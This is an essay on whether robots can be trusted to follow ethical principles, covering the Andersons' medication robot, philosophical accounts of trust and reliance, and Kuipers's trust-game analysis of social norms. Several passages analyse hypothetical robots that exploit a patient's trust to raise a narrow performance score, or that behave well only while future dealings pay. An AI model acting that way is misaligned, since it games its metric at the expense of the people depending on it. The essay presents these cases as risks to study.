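# Can a robot be trusted to follow ethical principles?

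## Robots, ethical principles and the meaning of trust

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines that use ethical principles to guide their own choices. Philosophers and computer scientists began to treat it as a field in the mid-2000s. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, distinguish it from the ethics of the people who use machines. A rule that nurses must not use a hospital robot to spy on patients concerns the users, while a rule that the robot itself applies when a patient waves it away belongs to machine ethics.

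When a toaster catches fire, its designers may be at fault, but the toaster is not judged morally, and ordinary product safety is enough to deal with the problem. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, argue that product safety is not enough for a machine that works away from its designers and responds flexibly to its surroundings. Such a machine might cause harm unknowingly and be as blameless as the toaster, but that would not help the person harmed. Its makers may not have foreseen the harm either, since hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex system and often none of them understands how the parts will behave together. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, makes a similar point about chess programs, whose programmers cannot foresee every move and would lose to them.

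Much of this discussion concerns care of the sick and old, where people hope robots will make up for a shortage of caregivers. According to *Machine Ethics in Care*, this hope assumes that nobody has to supervise the robot all the time. The robot then has to make some moral decisions itself, and patients, relatives and doctors have to depend on these decisions without checking each one, which raises the question of trust.

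### Four kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor gives the classification that most of the field uses. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, like a cash machine that limits daily withdrawals. An *explicit ethical agent* processes ethical information about many kinds of situations and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* does this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

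In medication care, a pillbox with a buzzer is an ethical impact agent, a dispenser that locks after the daily dose is an implicit ethical agent, and a human nurse is a full ethical agent. Real products can combine these types. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, a home companion robot that tracks its user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. ElliQ also cannot access financial data, even if the user asks it to. This block is implicit ethics because it leaves the robot no decision to make.

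Moor recommends that research aim for explicit ethical agents, because full agency is too ambitious for now and implicit agency is not ambitious enough. He rejects the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot really do ethics, since a chess computer has no consciousness and still plays good chess. In his view, the machine only needs to get the right information and process it acceptably. This seems a fair answer if the worry is about good conduct, but philosophers disagree about whether trust requires more than that.

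### The medication robot

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built an early explicit ethical agent, which is the running example here. As they describe in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they programmed Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind patients to take their medicine. Nao can walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, normally a doctor.

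The robot's duties can conflict when the patient refuses to take the medicine. It has three: to see that the patient gets the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm that a missed dose might cause, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, whom the Andersons assume to be a competent adult. Philosophers call these *prima facie* duties because each one binds unless a stronger one overrides it. Reminding the patient too often or telling the doctor too soon violates the patient's autonomy, but waiting too long may let the patient come to harm.

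The doctor specifies in advance when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the dose could do, and how long before that good is lost. The robot uses this information to calculate how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and it recalculates as time passes.

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson rate an action with a row of numbers, positive for each duty it satisfies and negative for each duty it violates. Harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1, and benefit runs from −2 to +2. In their example, a patient refuses a medicine, and going without it would do some harm. The table adds a zero for benefit to keep this case simple. It also adds a contrasting case in which the medicine would only make the patient somewhat more comfortable.

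| Case and action | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful to miss: notify | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Harmful to miss: do not notify | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Difference** | **2** | **0** | **−2** |
| Comfort only: notify | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Comfort only: do not notify | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

The robot compares the differences with a principle that a learning program derived from cases on which ethicists agree. Under that principle, notifying is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

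- the difference for harm is 1 or more;
- the difference for benefit is 3 or more;
- the difference is at least −1 for harm, at least −3 for benefit and at least −1 for autonomy.

In the harmful case the difference for harm is 2, which meets the first condition, so the robot emails the doctor. In the comfort case the difference for harm is 0, the difference for benefit falls one short, and the loss of autonomy is too large for the last condition, so the robot leaves the patient alone. Adding up the differences would give zero in both cases. The principle separates them because it sets a lower threshold for preventing harm than for doing good.

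How a robot should respond when someone puts off medicine can change during a morning. In a scenario from Anderson and Anderson, a resident deep in conversation delays taking a medicine meant to make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts the delay. Later, because a doctor has warned that he will soon be in much pain, the robot reminds him again. When he ignores it, the robot explains the problem to him, gets no answer, and goes to find a nurse.

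Later versions are more elaborate. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, describe one that scores six actions on seven duties, including keeping commitments and keeping the battery charged. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report that the method ran in simulation and on a real robot.

A robot can follow its principle and still do something that other ethicists, or the same ones, would question. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, an earlier program trained to advise health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. In one training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would probably save his life, and the ethicists judge that the health worker should accept. MedEthEx can represent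 this judgment because its scale gives +2 for accepting a refusal that the health worker believes is fully autonomous and only +1 for accepting a doubtful one. The reminder robot's autonomy scale stops at +1, and its principle lets a large enough difference in harm decide the matter alone, so it would notify the doctor about the same patient. This is defensible, since emailing a doctor does not force the patient to take the drug. But a patient who considered his decision final might reasonably want to know about this before relying on the robot's discretion.

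### Written principles and learned conduct

*Artificial Morality*, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, discusses strategies for building moral machines that the field now sorts into top-down and bottom-up. In *top-down* design, programmers turn an explicit moral theory or set of rules into an algorithm. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known rules of this sort. In *bottom-up* design, the machine learns how to behave through training or experience, without anyone having to write ethical principles down.

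The Andersons' method combines elements of each. A program learned the principle from cases that ethicists had judged, and the Andersons then fixed the result in the robot's code, so the robot learns no new ethics on the ward. MedEthEx trained on only 4 cases and, as Susan Anderson told Quartz, then gave appropriate answers in the remaining 14. But those 14 involved the same narrow dilemma, with the same three duties and two possible actions, and the project's own ethicist helped to settle which answers were correct. The result is good evidence that a principle can generalise within a small domain, but little evidence of how a robot would behave in a busy household.

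The usual argument for trusting robots designed top-down is that their behaviour is predictable. Alaieri and Vellino argue in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that people need to know which principles a robot applies and be able to predict how it will apply them. They also want the robot's decisions to be explainable afterwards. They cite as a warning Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter followers, some of whom got it to make racist remarks in less than a day. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* also bases its case on predictable behaviour and on decisions that people can scrutinise.

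Predictability is useful, but it is easy to achieve and not enough on its own. A robot that emails the doctor whenever a patient first refuses is perfectly predictable, and most patients would hate it. Rules also have exceptions their writers did not foresee. Alaieri and Vellino themselves end up favouring a hybrid, in which fixed rules forbid the worst actions and the robot learns within those limits.

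### Where a principle can fail

Alaieri and Vellino divide a robot's path to action into five steps: obtaining information, analysing it, generating alternative actions, selecting one, and performing it. They regard generating and selecting actions as the key steps for ethics. The example of the medication robot suggests that the other steps deserve nearly as much attention, because a failure at any of the five can prevent a robot from following a sound principle.

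Suppose the doctor enters "no harm" for a medicine that is dangerous to miss. Because of this bad information, the difference for harm stays at 0, and the robot keeps quiet while the patient gets worse. The robot's analysis may also be wrong, for example if it treats "I'll take it after lunch" as a refusal. If its list of alternatives holds only reminding, accepting and notifying, it can't choose to ask the patient whether the pills make him sick, however good its principle is. When the robot selects an action, the principle may be wrong or too coarse, as with the religious patient. Even if the robot selects correctly, it may then send an email that nobody opens.

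Strictly, only the failure at selection is a failure of the ethical principle, but that distinction does not help the patient. Anyone who wants to depend on the robot needs some assurance about the whole process, including the steps that depend on what a doctor types and whether a doctor checks an inbox.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, people use "trust" to mean several different things. *Reliance* is acting on the expectation that something will behave in a certain way, whatever its reasons. A nurse who stops doing the ten o'clock round because the robot does it relies on the robot, much as she relies on the lift. *Trust* is willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act well. A patient trusts the robot in this sense if he lets it judge when to tell his doctor about his refusals, expecting it to judge decently. Accounts differ on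 what else trust requires, and some add conditions that no present robot could meet.

A robot's *trustworthiness* consists of the qualities that justify trusting it. For the medication robot, these would include a defensible principle, accurate inputs and messages that arrive. *Perceived trustworthiness* is how far people believe the robot has those qualities, whether or not it does.

Trust, trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness often occur together, but a robot can have any one of them without the others. For example, a robot with a sound principle and correct settings might be assigned to a patient who thinks it is a spy. He hides his pills from it and tells it nothing. The robot is trustworthy, but the patient doesn't think it is and doesn't trust it.

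If the robot had a charming voice and a wrong harm setting, the patient's daughter might watch it for an afternoon and become convinced that it is careful and honest. She might still drive over every morning to handle the medicine herself, because a mistake could kill her father and she will not take that chance with any machine. The robot would then have perceived trustworthiness, but it would not be trustworthy, and she would not trust it with the medicine.

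Trust alone is the hardest to find, since expecting something to act well usually involves some belief about what it is like. But a patient on a ward may rely on the same badly set robot without ever having formed an opinion of it, because the hospital put it there and he expects things in the hospital to go well. He is content to be vulnerable to the robot, but he ascribes no particular qualities to it, and it lacks the ones he needs. One could reply that he is really trusting the hospital.

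### Five positions

That reply is one of five positions on whether a robot can be trusted to follow ethical principles.

- People can rely on a robot but cannot properly trust it, because trust requires something of the trusted party that a machine lacks.
- A robot earns trust as a newcomer to a community does, by learning the social norms of the place and keeping them.
- Trust is justified only if engineers write the robot's principles down precisely and prove that its program obeys them.
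- A robot can learn to be morally reliable from examples, feedback or rules in ordinary language, without a proof.
- Trust belongs with the people and institutions that build, set up and answer for the robot.

The dispute is partly about evidence. The Andersons propose an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's answers with an ethicist's, but it is unclear whether any test can establish what a robot will do in untested cases. People also dispute what moral trust in a robot consists of, and whether psychologists can measure it separately from confidence that the machine works. Whether people's trust in robots changes with how the robots behave is another open question.

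## The view that a robot can be relied on but not trusted

Philosophers usually separate trust from reliance by what people feel when things go wrong. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) quotes an example by the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If a friend who is looking after a precious vase carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If the vase breaks because a shelf collapses, the owner may be just as upset, but it would be odd to want an apology from the shelf. Sceptics about trust in robots think that even a robot with ethical principles is like the shelf in this respect, so people can rely on it, and may be wise to, but cannot trust it.

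### Three accounts of trust

On the *rational* account, trust is a prediction. A patient trusts a nurse to bring the right pills if he has weighed up what he knows about her and expects her to bring them, whatever her reasons for doing so.

On the *affective* account, which Annette Baier and Karen Jones developed, the patient also expects the nurse to act from goodwill towards him. Jones adds that the thought of him counting on her must move the nurse to act. So she has to be careful with the pills at least partly because he depends on her, and fear of losing her job would not be enough.

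On the *normative* account, the patient thinks not only that the nurse will bring the pills but that she ought to. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff 2023) summarises Hawley's version, in which trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and will keep it. Distrusting her means believing that she has the commitment but deciding not to rely on her to keep it. Neither attitude fits if she has no such commitment. A patient has no reason to distrust his nurse for not bringing him a newspaper if she never undertook to bring one.

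Baier's best-known example shows what goodwill and commitment add to prediction. According to an old story, the people of Königsberg planned part of their day around Immanuel Kant's punctual walk. They relied on him but did not trust him. If he had stayed at home one afternoon, he would have upset their plans but not betrayed them, because he did not walk for their sake and had promised them nothing. The rational account has trouble with this case, since the neighbours predicted Kant's behaviour very well.

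### Ryan's argument

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses these accounts to argue that AI is not the sort of thing anyone can trust. Ryan criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines call for the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. He does not object to trusting the people. He lists five components of trust and checks AI against each. The table shows which components each account requires, and its last column applies his conclusions to the medication robot.

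| Component of trust | Rational | Affective | Normative | Does the robot qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is confident that it will do the task | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| He believes that it is competent | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| He is vulnerable to what it does | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Its failure could be a betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
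| It has the right motive | Not required | Goodwill | Commitment to him | No |

Trust in a robot can, in principle, meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. A patient may doubt a particular robot, but better engineering could change his mind, and he is vulnerable to a robot that decides when to tell his doctor about a missed dose.

A computer that won't start, a broken lift and a dog that tears up the sofa can disappoint people, but Ryan thinks that none of them can betray anyone. He also discusses a case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a driverless car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. In the scenario, Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but Johnny-Bot won't drive through a red light and resists when Tavani tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but admits that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny-Bot of betrayal, because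 its program left it no choice.

As for motive, the affective account requires the trusted party to care, and Ryan argues that a machine without feelings does not care about anything, however well it imitates concern. The normative account requires that people can properly blame the trusted party. Ryan thinks the blame belongs with the people who develop and use AI, even when it does something they did not foresee.

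This leaves the rational account, which AI does satisfy, but Ryan denies that this account describes trust. He uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they trust him. Ryan thinks this is plainly wrong, because if they know why he treats them well, he could disappoint them but not betray them, and so they merely rely on him. He also borrows Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people who see the same evidence should agree about reliability but may differ about whom to trust, and that people sometimes trust someone with a poor record.

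Ryan concludes that AI ethicists should replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or simply stop using it. He thinks calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people, encourages people to treat machines as if they had feelings, and draws attention away from those who should be held responsible for the machines. If a driverless car crashes because its software made a bad decision, the manufacturer should not be able to blame the car.

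Others have reached similar conclusions. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, observes that AI systems, unlike human clinicians, have no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interests. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes (2010), in *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?*, consider the two kinds of technology that seem best suited to trust: intelligent systems that interact with users, and complex sociotechnical systems, which combine machines with people and organisations. A hospital with its robots, nurses and email would be an example of the second. They conclude that trustworthiness that involves motives does not straightforwardly apply to either kind, and that any notion that did apply would have to differ greatly from trustworthiness between people.

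This claim is more modest than Ryan's and easier to defend, because it allows for a less demanding notion of trust that suits machines. Ryan insists that such a notion would not be trust. Few people believe that the medication robot has feelings, so his argument depends heavily on whether trust requires a motive.

### Whether trust requires a motive

Several philosophers dispute the view that a robot can be relied on but not trusted. Mark Coeckelbergh allows for a "quasi-trust" that requires only that the robot appear to be a social partner, which Ryan dismisses as misplaced trust. C. Thi Nguyen, whose account Viehoff discusses at length, thinks that trusting something means relying on it without stopping to ask whether it will come through. In this sense, a climber can trust a rope, and anyone can trust the ground. A patient who has stopped watching the clock because a robot will remind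 him also literally trusts the robot, and he can do so without imagining that it likes him.

Viehoff asks which concept of trust it would be best to have. He suggests that a good one should distinguish trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and make cooperation possible, make sense of people's feelings when trust fails, and leave room for distrust. He finds that no concept is clearly best. Nguyen's account implies that the people of Königsberg trusted Kant as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would appear, which sounds wrong. It also has difficulty explaining how someone can trust a nurse and still phone every morning to check. But if only agents can be trusted, there is no good way to distinguish a machine that someone keeps checking from one that he has built into his life, a difference that matters a good deal to a patient.

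On Nguyen's account, a patient can trust the medication robot, but the account gives little help in deciding when that trust is justified. A patient who has stopped asking questions is in the most danger if the doctor has typed in the wrong harm setting.

There are also objections to Ryan's claim about betrayal. In *Trust in Technological Systems*, Nickel (2011) argues that people trust artefacts directly, a stronger claim than in his joint paper of the year before. People get angry at a car that won't start or a computer that won't print, and he thinks that merely having predicted it would work would not explain the anger. Someone who bets on heads has no right to be angry at a coin that lands tails, but he may fairly be annoyed at a coin that a vending machine rejects, because coins are supposed to work there. Nickel calls this attitude *entitlement*, meaning that the user thinks the artefact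 is worth relying on and also that it ought to perform, given its purpose. By this standard, a patient trusts the robot if he would be indignant, and not just surprised, to learn that it had emailed his doctor over a vitamin pill.

Nickel claims only that people have this attitude and leaves open whether it is ultimately legitimate. Ryan could accept everything he says and add that angry people often blame the wrong thing.

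Viehoff suggests that the betrayal in broken trust may be no more than the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation, which a violinist whose bow fails during a concert also suffers. But such a reversal doesn't seem to be enough for betrayal. A patient whose nurse misses his dose because she has been in a car accident suffers one too, and he would be wrong to feel betrayed.

So the sceptics are probably right that the medication robot cannot betray anyone, but it is less clear why a patient should mind. The women in Potter's example care about their employer's motive partly because it is insulting, but also because they can predict from it, as they cannot from his record, what he would do if the law changed or the inspectors stopped coming. The robot has no bad motive restrained by fear. The Andersons fixed its principle in its code, so it makes the same calculation whether or not a doctor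 is watching, and in that respect it is safer than the employer.

But goodwill also helps in situations that nobody planned for. A nurse who cares about a patient may notice that he has trouble swallowing, even though nobody told her to look, while the robot will keep reminding him. Anyone who wants to depend on the robot in such situations needs a substitute for goodwill, whether they call their attitude trust or reliance.

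### Whether a machine can have commitments

The normative account may look more promising for robots, since engineers can build one that keeps its word. A later version of the Andersons' system includes keeping commitments among its duties. If such a robot told a patient it would wait until noon to email the doctor, its program could count that commitment as a reason not to send the email at eleven.

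Whether the robot would then *have* a commitment is a separate question. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, whose account Donati summarises, think that artefacts have obligations that come from their functions. Some of these depend on what the designers intended, and others on the performance that keeps the artefact useful. On their account, a machine is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, which does not require feelings. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), which examines what it would mean for an AI system to be honest, rejects this step, doubting that a tool can have the kind of commitments or obligations that trustworthiness requires.

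Their doubt seems reasonable if making a commitment means that others can hold you to it. When a nurse breaks a promise, the patient can demand an explanation, and the nurse can feel ashamed and make amends. The robot can play a recorded apology, but blaming it achieves nothing unless somebody changes its program.

A function provides a useful standard of correct performance. But a thermostat has a function too, so on this account it seems a thermostat could be trustworthy in the same sense as a care robot. Donati objects that such a broad notion of trust includes relationships with nothing moral about them, and so fails to capture what is special about machines that make decisions affecting people's lives.

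### Whether reliability is enough

The philosophers Dorsch and Deroy take the sceptical view further, arguing that machines cannot currently be morally trustworthy and that users would gain little if they were.

Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff handle calls alleging child mistreatment. It gives each case a score out of 20. Above a certain score an investigation is mandatory, and otherwise a human screener decides whether to investigate. It is hard for the screener to know when to override the score. This would be no easier if a person of perfect conscience had produced the score, because someone can have a good conscience without knowing which facts predict abuse.

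Dorsch and Deroy think it would help if a machine reported how reliable its own output is. A score of 18 should carry more weight if the system is 80% confident in it than if it is 20% confident. They also want the system to show what its confidence depends on, for instance by reporting that it would drop to 20% without a parent's recent drug charge. Dorsch and Deroy call such machines "quasi-metacognitive" because they monitor their own performance without self-awareness. They cite experiments published by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, in which confidence scores helped people judge when to rely on an AI system.

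The F1 score, one of the measures they suggest, does not help a screener decide whether to doubt the system's score for a particular family. It combines *precision*, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, with *recall*, the share of real cases that it catches, and equals twice their product divided by their sum. A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72. This figure summarizes the system's record over a whole set of test cases, so it is the same for every family. The screener needs a probability for the individual case, and it has to be accurate in the sense that about 80% of the judgments made with 80% confidence turn out to be right.

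The medication robot could easily adopt part of this proposal. It could report its margin, for instance that the difference for harm was 2 when 1 was enough to notify the doctor. It could also report that it would have left the patient alone if the doctor had entered that the medicine would only make the patient more comfortable. A nurse who knew the patient might then spot a wrong setting at once.

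However, a margin is different from the probability of being right, which engineers can calculate only if they have many cases with a known right answer. Dorsch and Deroy limit their proposal to systems that have such a "ground truth". Child welfare staff can check later whether a family came to their attention again, but nobody can check in the same way whether an email struck the right balance between a patient's health and his autonomy. The Andersons used ethicists' judgments in cases where the ethicists agreed, but a patient is most likely to want reassurance about the cases where they disagree.

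Dorsch and Deroy explain that trust in someone's character can make up for the lack of a track record. A woman might let her partner cut her hair although he has never cut anyone's, because she knows that he will be careful and that he cares how she would feel. They think trust isn't needed in this way for the systems they discuss, since developers can establish in advance how reliable those systems are. But it is doubtful that developers can do this for a robot that makes moral decisions in homes they have never seen.

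Zanotti and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Trusting*, object that reliability is too narrow a goal. A system that detects skin cancer may do very well in testing but perform worse on dark skin because its training data included too few examples. It may also give no reasons for its diagnoses, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a wrong one. They propose a separate notion of trust for AI. Like trust between people, it presupposes reliability, adds an ethical element, and gives some assurance to those who are vulnerable. But the ethical element includes qualities such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy, so the machine doesn't need motives.

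This avoids the charge that trustworthy AI is a contradiction in terms, but it concedes much to Ryan, since the new notion is openly different from trust between people. Ryan could also reply that "reliable" is always short for "reliable at something". Nickel notes that engineers define reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. A hospital could include respect for refusals in the required function, and patients with strong accents in the stated conditions. Zanotti and colleagues answer that including ethics in reliability would turn ethics into a technical problem for designers and let everyone else forget their responsibilities. That could happen, but a list of requirements for "trustworthy" AI could just as easily have the same effect.

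Donati has a different reason for thinking that mere reliance is not enough. An assistive robot or a driverless car makes decisions that can do serious harm, whereas a failed thermostat leaves people cold for a while. She places such machines between persons and objects. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) similarly describes people's relationship with AI as partly like a relationship with another person and partly like one with an institution.

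Discretion makes the difference, not the amount of harm, since a lift can kill people too. Donati considers the landmine, a simple object with terrible effects, and answers that an autonomous weapon assesses the situation and decides whether to attack, while a landmine just goes off. Similarly, a pillbox with a buzzer does only what its owner sets it to do, but the medication robot weighs his refusal against his health and may bypass him.

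Nickel's more recent work, which Viehoff describes, builds an account of trust on this idea. Nickel holds that trusting something means giving it discretion over what one values, while expecting that it will serve its purpose and that it ought to. A machine can have such discretion, but if it fails, people should blame its designers. Viehoff sees some reason to prefer a moderate account like this one. It suits the robot better than Nguyen's because it explains how a patient could trust the robot to choose when to remind him but not when to tell his doctor.

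### Responsibility and the word "trustworthy"

Ryan worries that talk of trustworthy AI lets companies escape responsibility. This assumes that people who hear AI called trustworthy will infer that the AI itself is responsible, and they may not. Viehoff cites research suggesting that people who are willing to judge AI in terms of trust are no more likely than others to hold it fully responsible.

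He also points out a drawback of Ryan's proposal. If nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust one either, and all a person can do is decline to rely on it. A patient on a ward often doesn't have that option, because the hospital has already put the robot by his bed. If he says he distrusts it, he tells the staff that it ought to meet some standard and that he doubts it will. Viehoff thinks being able to protest in this way may matter more than the risk that the word "trust" will make some people gullible. He admits that this is partly an empirical question and doesn't claim to have settled it.

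In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) accepts most of the sceptics' case, including the danger to responsibility, but doubts that people will switch to the term "reliable AI". The United States, China and the European Union had all adopted the phrase "trustworthy AI" in official documents by 2021, and the field has grown too large for philosophers to correct its vocabulary. Freiman would rather they worked for more public involvement in decisions about AI and paid attention to distrust, which can reveal who has power over whom.

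The sceptics can accept calling a robot trustworthy and still keep their point about responsibility. Joanna Bryson, whose argument Freiman reviews, notes that complex organisations already record who did what and why, and that car manufacturers answer for accidents. Software companies could do the same. If a hospital recorded who entered each harm setting and who was supposed to read the robot's emails, it would know whom to ask when something went wrong, even if it called the robot trustworthy.

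### What changes if the sceptics are right

If the sceptics are right, the hospital can still use the medication robot, and the engineers' work is much the same. The brochure should call the robot reliable and list the tasks it does reliably. The makers would have a reason to leave out recorded apologies and expressions of concern, since these suggest to patients that the robot cares what happens to them. A patient with a complaint should take it to the hospital or the manufacturer.

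Whether the question is one of reliability or trust also affects who gets to decide. If O'Neill is right that competent people with the same evidence should agree about reliability, the hospital could examine the robot's record once and decide for every ward. But patients may reasonably disagree about whether to trust the robot. For example, a patient who refuses a drug on religious grounds may accept that the robot is perfectly reliable, but object to it because it reliably applies a principle he rejects.

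What a patient loses by being able to rely on a robot but not trust it probably depends on the kind of care. *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?* (2025), an article about social care robots, distinguishes rational, motivational, and personal or intimate levels of trust. A competent adult who needs a reminder to take a pill may be content with the rational level. Someone who needs help to eat or wash may want a carer who cares how they are, and a robot's record of good performance would not satisfy that wish.

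Much of the dispute is about words. Ryan could agree with Nickel and with Zanotti and colleagues that the robot has no goodwill, that it can let people down, and that people should answer for it when it does. Adopting each other's terms would not require any of them to change their predictions about what the robot will do.

Saying "rely on" instead of "trust" does not settle what evidence people need about the robot. People give a nurse some latitude because they know something about her character, so they have reason to expect decent conduct even in a situation she has never faced. With the robot, they need some other reason. Its record helps where new situations resemble old ones, but a robot that has handled a thousand ordinary refusals may never have met a patient who refuses because the pills make him sick.

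## The view that a robot earns trust by keeping social norms

Drivers go through green lights at speed because they expect strangers on the crossing road to stop. They know nothing about the strangers' characters, but they can count on a norm that almost everyone keeps. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thinks people could come to trust robots in a similar way. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), he argues that a robot has to follow the norms of the society it works in and show people that it follows them, but does not have to be a true moral agent, able to take responsibility for what it does. If he is right, people could expect decent conduct even from a robot that lacks goodwill or commitment, as sceptics say robots do.

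### Why societies have norms

Kuipers starts from cooperation, whereas many people think of morality as the foundation of good behaviour and of trust as a response to it. People who work together can gain far more than they could separately, but each is vulnerable to a partner who takes the benefit and gives nothing back. Cooperation therefore needs trust, and societies adopt norms to discourage their members from exploiting it. He counts laws, moral duties and mere conventions, such as driving on the right, as norms. In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI* (2020), he gives the example of a café that leaves condiments out for its customers. Each customer gives up the small gain of pocketing extras, so the condiments stay available to everyone.

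Robots raise a problem here because of how AI programs commonly choose actions. The program gives each possible outcome a number, called its *utility*. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action will lead to it, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. Utility could include other people's welfare, but Kuipers says that in practice it usually represents the agent's own reward, because richer measures are hard to build. A robot with such a narrow utility could exploit a person's trust to increase its own reward.

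### A trust game

In a simple game that makes the problem precise, a person has 10 and can keep it or send it to a robot. If the person sends it, the amount triples to 30, and the robot returns either 15 or nothing. This is a version of a game that *Social Priors* (2026), a paper on how language models treat their users, traces to Berg and colleagues in 1995.

| What happens | Person ends with | Robot ends with | Total |
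|---|---|---|---|
| The person sends nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The person sends 10 and the robot returns 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| The person sends 10 and the robot returns nothing | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If the robot values only its own return, it will keep all 30 rather than return 15. A person who foresees this sends nothing. The person then ends with 10 instead of 15 and the robot with 0 instead of 15, so the robot's selfishness leaves both worse off. Promising to return 15 would not help, because the robot would still gain by breaking its promise.

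A medication robot has no use for money, but it might still gain by exploiting a patient's trust if its makers score it only on how many doses patients take. A patient makes himself vulnerable when he admits that he sometimes skips his evening pill, and the robot could raise its score for a while by nagging him and reporting him every night. Once he expects this, he tells the robot nothing and flushes the pills away, so it loses the information it needs to help him.

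People seem to expect machines to be selfish. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played five games, some of them knowing that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. Those who knew expected it to be self-serving and cooperated less, and both players lost money as a result. Because this expectation made people hold back, they could do the same with a perfectly fair robot, so it matters that people can see how a robot behaves.

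### Repetition, reputation and a richer utility

If the game repeats, even a selfish robot may have a reason to return money. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that the person never sends money again once the robot returns nothing. A robot that returns 15 every round earns 15 + 15*d* + 15*d*² + … = 15/(1 − *d*) on average. If it keeps everything in the first round, it earns 30 and then nothing more. Returning 15 each round is therefore at least as good when *d* is 1/2 or more. When *d* is 0.9, for example, it earns the robot 150 on average.

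But this depends on neither player knowing which round will be the last. If both know there will be ten rounds, the robot will keep the money in the tenth, so the person will not send any. The robot then has nothing to lose by keeping the money in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A medication robot that behaved well only for the sake of future dealings would have the least reason to do so on the day before a patient went home. Kuipers's *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) calls such solutions fragile for this reason, and because the analysis assumes the same game is played over and over, which rarely happens in daily life.

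Real people may be easier to win over than this theory suggests. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found high levels of cooperation among 126 people who played a repeated cooperation game, with no fixed end, against a chatbot. But everyone could chat with the machine, so it is hard to say how much of the cooperation was due to repetition.

Reputation extends the same incentive to people the robot has not yet met. By keeping the money, the robot gains 15, but it loses 15 for every later person who hears about it and stays away, so betrayal is a net loss once two people do so. If only one betrayal in five is discovered, however, each discovery has to keep more than five people away for betrayal to be a net loss on average. The robot itself does not mind being shunned. Kuipers says that at present only its designer, manufacturer or owner does, but he thinks this is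 enough to hold robots to the standard.

Kuipers prefers to change the robot's utility, and illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two partners in crime separately and invite each to testify against the other. If neither testifies, each gets one year in jail, and if both do, each gets three. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets four. Testifying saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so two selfish prisoners both testify and serve three years each instead of one. Kuipers adds 1 to a prisoner's utility for staying silent, the cooperative choice, and subtracts 1 for testifying. This difference of 2 outweighs the year saved, so both stay silent.

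Whether the robot cooperates depends on the size of the bonus and penalty. In *AI and Society* (2023), Kuipers uses a version in which two cooperators get 3 each, while someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Defecting gains 2, so the same bonus and penalty only produce a tie. Kuipers admits that the method is sensitive to the values chosen. In the trust game, where keeping the money gains 15, a bonus and penalty of 1 would change nothing. If they were 8, the robot would return the money, because returning it would score 23 and keeping it 22. But if someone sent the robot 100 instead of 10, it would gain 150 by keeping everything and would do so.

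Concern for total welfare would not give the robot a reason to return anything either, since the total is 30 whatever it does. A robot that disliked unequal outcomes would do better. But the simpler lesson of the trust game seems to be that the robot should treat the norm as a limit on what it may do, rather than as one more quantity to weigh against its gains. On this view, a trustworthy robot returns the 15 even when it would gain more by keeping it.

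### How a robot could represent and apply norms

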